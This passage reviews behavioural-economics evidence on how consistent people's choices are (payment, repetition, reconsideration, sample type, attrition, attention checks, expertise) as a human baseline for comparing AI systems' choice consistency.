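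Repeated feedback in a market does more than payment to make people's choices consistent. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in a second-price auction, where the next-best bid sets the price. The first auction produced the usual reversals, both with and without financial incentives. After five auctions, bids were generally consistent with choices, and the usual reversal was no more common than the opposite one. Repetition didn't have the same effect when people priced bets individually. So a person may look much more consistent after several auctions than on their first attempt, whatever they earn.

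How experimenters ask for a value also matters. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) compares asking people to value a bet in cash with asking them to state an equivalent probability of winning. Preference reversals were less common with probabilities, and a model of random choice could account for those that remained. The paper also reports that people who made more errors within one method sometimes showed fewer reversals between methods, so a low reversal rate isn't always a sign of careful choice.

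### Changes in preference and changes in consistency

Payment can change which option a person usually picks (their preference) without changing how often their choices conflict (their consistency), or the reverse. Studies of risk often measure only the change in preference.

Holt and Laury's ten choices, with the payoffs described earlier, show the difference. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and switches in the fifth, where the riskier lottery earns $1.98 on average and the safer one $1.80. A more cautious person might wait until the seventh row. Both switch exactly once, so both are consistent. If real prizes 20 times as large lead the first person to wait until the seventh row too, that person has become more cautious but is still consistent. The new answers don't contradict the earlier ones, because a choice involving $77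 is different from a choice involving $3.85.

Consistency can also change without changing the usual measure of caution, which is the number of times someone takes the safer lottery. Suppose the first person slips twice, taking the riskier lottery in the second row and the safer one in the eighth. They now switch back and forth, but their measured caution is the same because they still take the safer lottery four times.

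This limits what we can learn from Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023), who gave four standard risk tasks to private investors, professional investors and students. Payment made no significant difference to their behaviour, whether the researchers compared different people or the same people with and without payment. That is good evidence that hypothetical questions can measure how cautious people are, and a reason not to assume that Holt and Laury's result applies everywhere. Evidence about price lists as a consistency test would have to include how many people switched back and forth in each condition.

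People make fewer contradictory choices when they have a strong preference, so preferences can also affect the consistency score. Berg and colleagues showed this in *Preference Reversals and Induced Risk Preferences* (2003) by giving participants artificial risk preferences. Participants earned points that determined their chance of winning a prize, and the researchers could reward caution or risk-taking by changing how points turned into chances. In one pair, the safer bet gave 23 points with a probability of 30/36 and otherwise 5, while the riskier bet gave 40 points or nothing at even odds. Both bets averaged 20 points, but under the scheme that rewarded caution, the safer bet was worth as much as a certain 16.5 points and the riskier bet only 6.2.

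Paid participants reversed in 16% of pairs under this scheme, compared with 37% under a scheme that rewarded average points, where the two bets in each pair were worth almost the same. Many of the reversals under that second scheme therefore cost people almost nothing. But a strong preference didn't always prevent reversals. Under a scheme that rewarded risk-taking, participants chose the long shot 85% of the time but priced it higher only 68% of the time, and they still reversed in 37% of pairs.

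The cautious scheme also produced the largest effect of payment on reversals in these experiments. In the later study, people given the same bets and instructions but paid a flat fee reversed in 40% of pairs, compared with the 16% above. This gap may not apply to people's own tastes, because participants had to work out what the scheme rewarded and then act on it, which someone on a flat fee has little reason to do. Higher pay moved average prices closer to what the schemes implied, but it didn't reliably reduce the spread of prices. In Smith and Walker's auctions, higher pay had reduced the spread but not improved the average.

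### The Allais paradox

The choices in the Allais paradox contradict each other only if one accepts expected utility theory. Many people choose 3,000 euros for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four.

If *U* is a person's utility and getting nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain 3,000 means that

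*U*(3,000) > 0.8 × *U*(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *U*(3,000) > 0.2 × *U*(4,000)

so the person should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

Some violations may be errors. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes mistakes more likely in the new choice. Suppose a person's tastes fit the theory, and they prefer the certain 3,000 by 4 units and therefore the 25% chance of 3,000 by 1 unit. Under the logit rule, they choose the certain 3,000 in 98% of attempts, but the 25% chance in only 73%. They would violate the theory in about 28% of attempts, almost always in the direction of the paradox. If the stakes count for four times as much, violations fall to about 2%, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

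This could be why Burke, Carter and colleagues found significantly fewer violations when the lotteries were real. But real money may instead have made people choose the more likely prize in the new choice too, which would be a shift in preference. Repeating each choice at each level of stakes would help separate the two explanations. Camerer and Hogarth found that attempts to remove such paradoxes with higher stakes had not clearly succeeded, which suggests that errors explain only some of the violations.

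Someone might also value certainty for its own sake. They, or an AI system, could give the same pair of answers every time, at any stakes, and still violate expected utility theory. Counting Allais violations is therefore a poor way to measure how often answers change.

### Budget choices in the laboratory and the supermarket

The cleanest test of whether payment changes CCEI scores would give everyone the same budgets and randomly assign who is paid. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two settings with real money, so its evidence is indirect.

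Chen and colleagues used the records of a supermarket chain in southern China to select 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. Of these, 1,055 also took part in an experiment, where they made 22 paid budget decisions like those in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Chen and colleagues then calculated how consistent each person's choices were in the supermarket and in the experiment.

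Shoppers' consistency scores in the supermarket and in the experiment were uncorrelated on all four indices the researchers used. Their choices were also more random in the supermarket, even though they were spending their own money on food they would eat. Real consequences are therefore not enough to make someone choose consistently, and the setting also matters. Chen and colleagues found that consistency varied with the season, time of day, discounts and shopping experience in the supermarket, and with practice over the rounds, rules of thumb and cognitive ability in the experiment.

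Part of the reason may be that supermarket records are a rough measure. The researchers combined all the meat a person bought in a month into one quantity with one average price, and they used shelf prices without discounts. A customer who stocked up on discounted pork could look inconsistent, because the records would show them buying more at a high price. A shopper may also be buying for a whole family. Noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. Chen and colleagues found that even within the supermarket, scores for different foods or different periods were generally only weakly related.

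Measurement error is unlikely to explain everything, though. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the true correlation were 0.5, but only 20% of the variation in supermarket scores and 60% of the variation in experimental scores were real rather than error. The observed correlation would then be 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.6), or about 0.17, which a sample of 1,055 people would normally be large enough to detect.

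Consistency carried over better between laboratory tasks. Another 302 customers divided budgets in three tasks about risk, sharing money with others, and food. Their consistency scores were moderately correlated across the tasks, most strongly between risk and sharing. Chen and colleagues also used an earlier study's data to calculate a correlation of 0.51 between consistency in choices about risk and consistency in choices about time. A paid budget experiment may therefore be a reasonable guide to people's consistency in other budget experiments, but a poor guide to their consistency when shopping.

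### Giving people a chance to reconsider

Besides paying people according to their choices, another way to reduce contradictions is to show them their conflicting answers and ask whether they want to change them. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 participants recruited at Cornell University, nearly all of student age. The participants made imaginary investment choices for their retirement and received $40.25 per session whatever they chose.

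The researchers presented the same choice in different ways. For example, one version showed an investment that had a 50% chance of leading to a second 50% chance of a large payoff, and another showed a 25% chance of the same payoff. Of the 237 participants who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26% initially answered the two versions of one such choice differently. After participants had made all their initial choices, the researchers used a computer to show them their conflicting answers side by side, ask whether it made sense to answer differently, and let them change either answer, both or neither.

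Across all comparisons, the returning participants made 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular choices, the kind a money pump exploits, fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. Both drops are much larger than the five-point difference between the pooled paid and unpaid studies of preference reversals, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

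Participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs of answers that already agreed. Participants changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the conflicting ones, so they weren't just changing answers whenever they could. This doesn't rule out the explanation, though, because participants may have taken a screen showing two conflicting answers as a sign that something was wrong. It would help to know whether people who had reconsidered once also gave more consistent answers to new questions without prompting.

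Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that the variance of people's errors fell by 70% from the initial choices to the end of the second session. They found no evidence of a systematic change in average caution, though their estimates of it were imprecise. On this evidence, reconsidering mostly made people more consistent without changing what they wanted.

One kind of inconsistency was as common at the end as at the beginning. Participants chose between a safe and a risky investment at age 50, sometimes with a greyed-out diagram showing how their earlier investments could have turned out. Under expected utility theory, these missed outcomes shouldn't matter, but some participants chose differently when they could see them. These people may care about what might have happened. If so, a researcher who counts their answers as errors is measuring disagreement with the theory.

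## Students, the general public and online workers

How consistent people look also depends on where researchers recruit them. Students are easy to recruit and live near the laboratory, but most people an AI system would advise or replace aren't students. The Dutch adults Choi and colleagues tested are a better sample of the public. They belonged to the CentERpanel, a weekly internet survey of more than 2,000 households designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

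### Budget choices in a Dutch household panel

The panel's CCEI scores were skewed, with an average of 0.881 and a median of 0.930. While 23% of participants had no violations, a tenth scored 0.676 or less, close to the average of 0.659 for simulated random choosers. An AI system that scored 0.90 would therefore score higher than the panel's average but lower than more than half of its members.

On average, dropping two or three of a person's 25 choices was enough to remove every violation.

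The online appendix by Choi and colleagues breaks the scores down by group.

| Group | Average CCEI | A tenth scored at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–34 | 0.920 | 0.734 |
| Aged 35–49 | 0.906 | 0.708 |
| Aged 50–64 | 0.863 | 0.666 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.843 | 0.595 |
| Low education | 0.863 | 0.665 |
| High education | 0.899 | 0.686 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 0.856 | 0.617 |
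| Household income of €5,000 a month or more | 0.901 | 0.729 |

Age makes the biggest difference. Participants under 50 averaged 0.912 and the rest averaged 0.856, so the AI system that scored 0.90 would look less consistent than the first group and more consistent than the second. When Choi and colleagues adjusted for all the characteristics at once, people over 50 still scored about 0.05 lower than people under 35. The gaps for education and income were around 0.03, and women scored about 0.02 lower than men.

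However, these characteristics together explained only about 7% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation was between people of similar age, education and income. Matching a human baseline to an AI system's intended users on these traits can correct the average score, but every group will still include both very consistent and very erratic people.

Choi and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which widened some of these gaps and narrowed others. The blue and red accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping their colours shouldn't matter to anyone who cares only about money. The researchers added a colour-swapped copy of each choice to a person's data and recalculated the CCEI. This lowers the scores of people who put more points in the more expensive account, because they could have had better prospects with the same budget. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The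 adjusted gap between people over 50 and those under 35 rose from about 0.05 to 0.08, and the gap between high and low education rose from about 0.03 to 0.06. The gaps for income and gender shrank by about half.

Students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley had done the original task in an earlier experiment. The 93 participants averaged 0.954, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch panel. The Berkeley group faced 50 budgets instead of 25, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves, so the gap would probably have been larger if both groups had faced the same number. Meta's Llama scored 0.953 on similar problems, which is above the Dutch average but about the same as the Berkeley average.

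It isn't clear why the Berkeley group did better. They worked in a laboratory, while the Dutch participants worked online at home, and the two groups also differed in country, age and education. Age alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the Dutch under-35s averaged only 0.920.

University participants don't always score better. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), only 20 of 154 people tested in laboratories at Berkeley and the University of California, Los Angeles had no violations. That is 13%, compared with 23% of the Dutch panel. But the laboratory participants had to divide their money among three assets instead of two, and they knew the exact probability of a payout for only one of the three. Dembo and colleagues attribute the low share to how demanding their test was. The two percentages, like any scores from different sets of budgets, shouldn't be compared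 directly.

### Consistency and household wealth

Choi and colleagues also tested whether the scores were related to people's wealth outside the experiment. For each household, they compared the score of the person most involved in its finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. The main analysis covered 517 households and adjusted for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. These estimates are imprecise, and the standard error of the main one is compatible with anything from about 3% to about a third.

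This doesn't prove that choosing consistently makes people richer. Someone who reads instructions carefully may do well on a budget task and also keep track of their bills, so carefulness could explain both. Wealth could also improve the score, because people with savings and shares get practice at dividing money between assets, which is what the task involves. To rule out either explanation, a researcher would need something that changed people's consistency without changing anything else about them.

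To test some rival explanations, Choi and colleagues added past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan to the analysis, one or two at a time, and the estimate hardly changed. It fell somewhat when they added Cognitive Reflection Test scores, which suggests that a general habit of checking one's answers accounts for part of the link. The remaining link could still come from something they didn't measure or measured badly.

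The link between scores and wealth does not prove cause, but it matters for human baselines because it suggests that low scores reflect more than boredom on the day. Boredom alone would be unlikely to predict wealth after so many adjustments. However, the evidence that laboratory scores predict behaviour elsewhere is mixed. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between people's scores in a budget experiment and their scores in the supermarket.

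### The same survey for three groups

The comparison between Berkeley and the Netherlands mixes up who took part, where they did the task and how many budgets they faced. Snowberg and Yariv (2018), in *Testing the Waters*, kept more of this constant by giving the same paid online survey to three groups:

- 819 of the 899 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech)
- about 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, income and gender
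- 995 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay

The survey covered risk, generosity, honesty, reasoning and several other subjects, and the typical participant in each group took about 35 minutes. When asked to share 100 tokens with a stranger, the students gave away 14 on average, the online workers 26 and the public 39. Students also put more money into risky investments. These differences don't measure how consistently people chose.

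To measure noise, Snowberg and Yariv asked some questions twice in slightly different forms. In one investment, the tokens a person put in had a 35% chance of tripling, and otherwise the person lost them. In another, the tokens had a 50% chance of growing to 2.5 times their number. Suppose each answer is the person's real attitude plus a random error, and the two errors are unrelated and equally large on average. Then

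share of variation due to noise = (variance of errors) / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors) = 1 − (correlation between the two answers)

For example, if the answers have a correlation of 0.57 across people, 43% of the variation is noise. The table gives this share for five of the eight measures. The last two are tests of implicit bias, which use reaction times.

| Pair of questions | US public | Online workers | Caltech students |
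|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 59% | 47% | 43% |
| Price lists about lotteries | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| Gifts to a stranger | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Implicit bias about race | 36% | 46% | 42% |
| Implicit bias about gender | 45% | 46% | 39% |

The students had the lowest share, or tied for the lowest, on every measure except implicit bias about race. When Snowberg and Yariv published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, they still concluded that answers were noisier outside the student sample.

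### Noise as a share and the size of errors

The share of variation due to noise depends on how much people's attitudes differ as well as on the size of their errors, so a group with a lower share doesn't necessarily make smaller errors. Suppose errors have a variance of 1 in each of two groups, while attitudes have a variance of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Noise then makes up 25% of the variation in the first group and 50% in the second, although individuals in both groups are equally erratic.

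This matters because the Caltech students' gifts and investments varied more from person to person than the public's. To get the typical size of an error, we can multiply the variance of the answers by the share of it that is noise, then take the square root. The figures below come from the standard errors that Snowberg and Yariv report for each average. They are in tokens out of every 100 that a person could give or invest, or that a lottery could pay.

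| Pair of questions | US public | Online workers | Caltech students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 22 | 18 | 21 |
| Price lists about lotteries | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Gifts to a stranger | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The students' errors were about half as large as the public's on the price lists, but only slightly smaller on gifts and nearly the same on investments. The shares alone are therefore not enough to judge whether students choose more consistently than other people.

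Some of the supposed noise may not be error. The first investment returned an average of 1.05 tokens for each token put in, and the second returned 1.25. A cautious person could sensibly put nothing into the first and a lot into the second, while a bolder person could invest heavily in both. Such differences lower the correlation even if nobody makes a mistake. The price lists are also limited as a test of consistency. Once a person picked a switching point, the online form filled in the remaining rows, which prevented the switching back and forth that price lists normally reveal as a contradiction.

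Pay may also help explain the gap between the groups. Students received a dollar for every 100 tokens, while the other two groups received a dollar for every 300. Students earned about $29 on average and the others a little over $10.

A later survey suggests that low pay wasn't the main cause of noise, since noise didn't consistently rise when pay was halved. In August 2019, Snowberg and Yariv gave the questions to another 1,264 Mechanical Turk workers at half the earlier rate. The share of noise fell from 47% to 43% on investments, but rose from 32% to 37% on price lists and from 18% to 20% on gifts. However, the two surveys were about three years apart, and the pay rates were not randomly assigned. Both groups also had some money at stake, so the comparison doesn't test hypothetical choices.

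### Why correlations can agree when noise differs

Snowberg and Yariv found more encouraging results for correlations, such as whether people who take more risks are also less generous. Of the 55 correlations they examined in each group, 23 were significantly positive in all three groups, significantly negative in all three, or not statistically significant in any. Only four were significantly positive in one group and significantly negative in another. For the other 28, the groups differed only in whether the correlation was significant.

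Noise can produce this pattern because, as with the supermarket scores, it pulls a correlation towards zero without changing its direction. Suppose the true correlation between risk-taking and generosity were 0.30 in every group. The students' noise on price lists and gifts (25% and 15%) would reduce it to 0.30 × √(0.75 × 0.85), or about 0.24. The public's noise (35% and 37%) would reduce it to about 0.19. The conclusion would be the same, but the link would look weaker among the public. A true correlation of 0.08 would shrink to about 0.06 among the students and 0.05 among the public. With these sample sizes, and at the 10% level that Snowberg and Yariv used, it would be just significant among the students and just insignificant among the public. In 20 of the 28 cases of partial disagreement, the correlation was insignificant among the public, compared with nine among the students, even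 though the student sample was smaller.

This is a good defence of using students in experiments on how attitudes relate to one another. It doesn't justify using them for a human baseline, because a baseline reports how high people score. Snowberg drew a similar distinction in an interview with the American Economic Association (AEA's *Beyond the lab* (2021)). Students discount the future less than other people do, which matters if a policy depends on the exact discount rate, but not if it depends only on people valuing the future less than the present. A claim that an AI system is more consistent than people similarly depends on the exact human score.

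### Laboratory or internet, volunteers or everyone

Since almost every Caltech undergraduate answered the survey, Snowberg and Yariv could compare students who volunteer for laboratory experiments with the whole student body. Of the 819 students, 350 had taken part in at least one experiment. The share of noise in these 350 students' answers was 48% on investments, 21% on price lists and 15% on gifts, compared with 43%, 25% and 15% for all students. These differences are too small to suggest that volunteers are more or less consistent. Frequent volunteers were slightly more cautious and less generous than average, contrary to the common worry that people who help researchers are unusually kind.

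Snowberg and Yariv then invited students to take the survey again in the laboratory, with the researchers in the room. Of the 97 who came, 96 had already taken it online. Their choices were much the same in both places, except that they were less generous and scored better on the reasoning questions in the laboratory. Both of these also changed when students repeated the survey online. Supervision showed no sign of making students less erratic. The share of noise rose from 41% to 45% on investments, from 18% to 23% on gifts and from 24% to 52% on price lists. The last increase is large, but with only 96 students and several measures, it could be partly chance. Some students may also have been bored, since they had answered the same questions within the past few months.

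So neither volunteering nor working online seems to explain why university participants often do better than the public. Selective admission to universities such as Caltech or Berkeley is the more likely reason. Caltech is extremely selective, and Snowberg and Yariv later added a couple of hundred students from the University of British Columbia in case Caltech's were unusual. According to the AEA article, both groups of students came closer than the public to the economist's ideal of a rational chooser.

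### Who is left at the end

A sample can start out representative and become less so as some people never start and others quit. Choi and colleagues invited 2,340 panel members, of whom 968 never logged in, 190 logged in but quit, and 1,182 finished. People who never logged in were younger than those who finished and more often had jobs. People who quit were much older than those who finished, with 46% aged 65 or over compared with 20%.

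These two kinds of loss nearly cancel out in the Dutch panel. If everyone who was missing had scored the same as the finishers in their age group, the average for all 2,340 would have been 0.883 instead of 0.881. But people who quit may have found the task more confusing than others of their age. In the extreme case where all 190 of them chose at random, the average among everyone who logged in would have been about 0.850, which is noticeably lower but still far above chance.

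Choi and colleagues also corrected statistically for missing people, and the differences between groups barely changed. For this, they assumed that how often someone had answered the panel's recent questionnaires was unrelated to their consistency, once other characteristics were taken into account. This is questionable, because a conscientious person might both answer more questionnaires and choose more carefully.

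Researchers can also remove people on purpose. In many online studies, they ask questions to test whether participants understood the instructions or are paying attention, and drop anyone who fails.

Suppose 100 people take a budget test. Eighty pay attention and average a CCEI of 0.92, while 20 click at random and average 0.66, so the overall average is 0.868. An attention check removes 15 of the random clickers but also five attentive people, and the remaining 80 people average 0.904. An AI system with a score of 0.89 would be more consistent than the average person before these exclusions and less consistent after them.

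Excluding participants who answer at random fits the best-effort rule. Under the intended-use rule, excluding them makes sense only if the people who make the real decisions read the forms they fill in.

Attention checks may change less than this example suggests. In the 2019 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 212 of the 1,264 participants failed at least one of three checks. When Snowberg and Yariv dropped these participants, the share of noise stayed at 43% on investments, rose from 37% to 38% on price lists and fell from 20% to 18% on gifts. The only clear difference was a slightly higher average score on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The checks seem to have removed people who were worse at reasoning problems rather than people whose choices were unusually erratic.

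Researchers also commonly clean up online data by dropping people who answer quickly, but Choi and colleagues' results give little support for using speed to identify inconsistent choosers. The correlation between response time and the CCEI was −0.075, so people who took longer were, if anything, slightly less consistent. Some fast participants may have rushed, while others may have found the task easy or followed a simple rule.

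### Would the same people score the same again?

Choi and colleagues' scores come from one sitting, and a person's score would probably vary between sittings. The CCEI depends on the worst contradiction in a person's choices, so a single careless click can lower it a lot, and each participant faced a different random set of budgets. Someone who scored 0.70 may be a poor decision-maker or may have slipped once on a budget where a slip lowers the score a lot.

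Von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström (2011) had also tested members of the Dutch panel, which allows a partial check on whether a person's consistency is stable. They used price lists about risk and estimated how often each person seemed to choose at random. They concluded that many people chose consistently but some had very high error rates. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two measures of consistency. The experiments used different tasks and methods, so this is not a true retest, but the low correlation is a reason not to treat one score as a fixed trait.

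Group results can be much steadier than individual ones. Snowberg and Yariv surveyed Caltech students in 2013 and 2015, and the spread of answers to the same investment question was almost identical in both years. Individual students may still have changed their answers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

Repeated testing can also change the people being tested. Over the same period, the students became much less generous to strangers. Among 500 students who took the Cognitive Reflection Test in both the spring and autumn of 2015, the average score rose from 1.67 to 1.95 out of three. Online workers who complete many surveys may have had similar practice, so Snowberg and Yariv reworded the well-known questions. A retest of consistency therefore has to separate ordinary variation in a person's answers from what they learned the first time.

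In a comparison with AI, a claim about the human average is therefore safer than one about individuals. Suppose a researcher runs a model 100 times, averages its scores, and reports that the average beats 60% of people. Each person took the test only once, so some of the low human scores come from a bad day, while averaging has smoothed out the model's bad runs. It would be fairer to compare single runs with single sittings, or to test each person several times and average those scores too.

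### Answers written by AI

The newest problem with online samples is that some answers may not come from people. In 2019, Snowberg and Yariv saw no sign that automated programs had completed their survey, and thought its interface would have been hard for such programs to use. That is much less reassuring now that AI systems can operate web pages and participants can ask a chatbot what to choose.

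AI-written answers are bad data in most surveys, but in a human baseline for AI they also mix the two groups being compared. In a made-up example, people average a CCEI of 0.88 and a model averages 0.99. If 15% of the participants secretly let the model choose for them, the human average rises to about 0.90, and the model's lead shrinks from 0.11 to about 0.09. If the participants' chatbots were less consistent than people, the human average would fall instead.

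Ordinary attention checks are unlikely to solve this, because a capable model can pass them. They could make it worse by removing tired people and keeping answers that a model wrote. Paying for choices might not help either. A participant who wants to earn more has a reason to ask for advice, especially if they think the task has a right answer.

Testing people in a supervised room is more dependable. Snowberg and Yariv's results suggest that moving students into a laboratory doesn't change most of their choices. The harder part is getting a cross-section of the public to come. If the people who stay away resemble those who quit the Dutch experiment, the baseline will include too few older people, who had the lowest scores in the panel.

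## Are experts more consistent?

Most people in these samples were amateurs at the decisions they faced. A company that builds an AI system for stockbrokers may prefer to compare it with stockbrokers, because it expects them to choose more consistently than students or the general public.

"Expert" can mean at least three things here. An economist who knows what GARP requires is trained in the theory of choice. A collector who swaps baseball cards every weekend has practice at one type of decision, and a baseball card dealer makes that type of decision for a living. One person can be all three, but a decision theorist may never have traded anything, and a dealer may never have heard of expected utility. Evidence about one kind of expert may not apply to the others.

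### Card dealers and collectors

The best-known evidence that experience helps comes from an experiment at a sportscard show in Florida. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2003) randomly gave each of 148 people, half of them dealers, one of two pieces of sports memorabilia and then offered to swap it for the other. People are often reluctant to give up something they have just received, which economists call the endowment effect.

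If everyone has a fixed favourite and swapping is no trouble, half of all participants should swap on average, whatever their tastes. Suppose 70% of people prefer item A. Then 30% of those who received A will swap, and so will 70% of those who received B. These two shares should add up to 100%. If they add up to less, some people must be keeping whichever item they happened to get.

About 45% of the dealers swapped, but only about 23% of the other visitors did. The swap shares for the two items therefore add up to roughly 90% for dealers and 46% for the others, so at least 10% of dealers and 54% of the others would have kept either item. Some of them may have liked both items equally, in which case keeping either one would be consistent. But that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the groups.

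Practice seems to matter more than profession. Collectors who weren't dealers but made six or more trades a month showed no significant reluctance to swap. They had typically been trading for several years.

Either learning or selection could explain this result, since people who hate parting with their cards are unlikely to trade often. In a 2011 follow-up, List randomly assigned some people extra trading experience, and they became more willing to swap. Because they were chosen at random, selection can't explain the difference, so people can learn to overcome the endowment effect. Selection may still account for part of the original gap between dealers and other visitors.

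Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A person may be unsure which item they like better, or unsure about trading itself, for example whether the other side is cheating them. Engelmann and Hollard suspected that uncertainty about trading was the main cause of people's reluctance to trade. In a series of exchanges, they made some participants give away the items they had received. When these participants could later choose freely whether to swap, the endowment effect had disappeared. A short laboratory exercise therefore had the same effect as years of trading had on List's collectors. This suggests that the collectors had become comfortable with swapping, rather than better at working out what they wanted.

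Such a specific lesson may not carry over to other kinds of contradiction, even within the same market. List (2002) found that professional card dealers could value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with a few worse cards added. The larger set can't be worth less, because its owner could throw the extra cards away. Card dealers could therefore be a demanding baseline for an AI system on one consistency test and an easier one on another.

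### Traders at the Chicago Board of Trade

List expected professional traders to resist another bias, myopic loss aversion. *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) compared 54 people who worked on the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students at the University of Maryland.

Participants received 100 units of money in each of nine rounds and chose how many to bet. A bet had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times its size; otherwise the participant lost it. Some bet one round at a time and saw each result before betting again. The others chose one bet for the next three rounds and saw only the combined result.

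The lottery was the same for everyone, but the schedule can matter to someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains. Suppose a person feels a loss δ times as strongly as a gain of the same size. For each unit they bet, a single round is worth

(1/3) × 2.5 − (2/3) × δ

which is positive only if δ is below 1.25. If they see three rounds together, the possible results are a gain of 7.5, a gain of 4, a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 3, so the block is worth

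(1/27) × 7.5 + (6/27) × 4 + (12/27) × 0.5 − (8/27) × 3δ

which is positive if δ is below about 1.56. A person with a δ of 1.4 would therefore turn down the bet one round at a time but accept it in blocks of three. They would lose in 67% of single rounds but end up behind in only 30% of blocks. Economists call this pattern myopic loss aversion, because it comes from looking at results over too short a period.

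The students bet an average of 51 units when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw combined results. The traders bet 45 and nearly 75. Combining the results raised the traders' bets by about 30 units and the students' by about 12. In a second part, the traders bet their own winnings from the first. They risked about 60% of their winnings when they saw only the combined result, and less than 40% when they saw each one.

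This surprised Haigh and List, who had expected the bias to be much weaker among professionals. They kept their main conclusion when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* (2005). *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes a later natural field experiment that also found the bias among professional traders. In a natural field experiment, people make decisions in their normal setting without knowing that anyone is studying them.

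The Chicago study measured consistency only indirectly. Each participant saw one schedule, so the contradiction is between similar groups who faced the same lottery, not within one person's choices. The "traders" also included clerks and other exchange employees. Haigh and List found no significant difference between the types of worker, but with only 54 people they could easily have missed one. Still, the clerks and employees weren't novices; they averaged about nine years on the floor.

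Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with professionals from the same exchange and found evidence in the professionals' favour. The study tested how people combine their own information with what they can infer from other people's decisions. Students behaved differently depending on whether they stood to gain or lose money, as they would if losses mattered more to them than gains. The professionals behaved the same way in both cases, and were better than students at judging how much they could learn from other people's decisions.

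Haigh and List had suggested that experience might help with riskless decisions, such as swapping memorabilia, but not with risky ones. That fits the results for card dealers but not the later study, in which professionals resisted a loss-related effect under uncertainty. Without a better explanation, it is hard to predict whether traders will do better than students on a new test.

### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

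Moral philosophers are experts in a different sense. They are trained to analyse difficult choices and look for contradictions in their own and other people's answers, but they seldom have to act on those choices. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this training makes philosophers' judgments more stable.

One of their examples is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People generally think pushing is worse. The order in which people read the two versions shouldn't affect whether they rate the two actions the same, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that it did. The table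 shows how many people rated the two actions the same.

| Group | Switch version first | Push version first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, and there is no sign that philosophers were more consistent than anyone else.

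Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave expertise a better chance to show an effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used trolley problems and a choice made famous by Kahneman and Tversky. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first programme, which describes the same outcome.

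Among the philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the descriptions gave the number of people saved, and 79% chose it when they gave the number of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%. Because each person was randomly assigned one description, at least 47% of the philosophers and 40% of the other academics would have chosen differently with the other wording. The effect was larger among the philosophers, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

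Of the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording, and 13% claimed expertise in them. Neither familiarity nor claimed expertise was associated with smaller effects. This is the closest the evidence comes to testing people trained in the theory of choice, but it relies on self-reported knowledge. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

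Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to reflect on each case, consider how other wordings might affect them, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but neither order nor wording affected them any less. Extra time was also not enough for the Nairobi students who could win a month's income.

One objection is that the participants may have been answering sensibly. Someone could read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", making the certain option seem better, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", making it seem worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the same wording should have produced the same answers when it appeared second, but it didn't. People who had already seen a similar case with the opposite wording gave answers closer to an even split. Experts should also have known that the numbers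 were meant to be exact.

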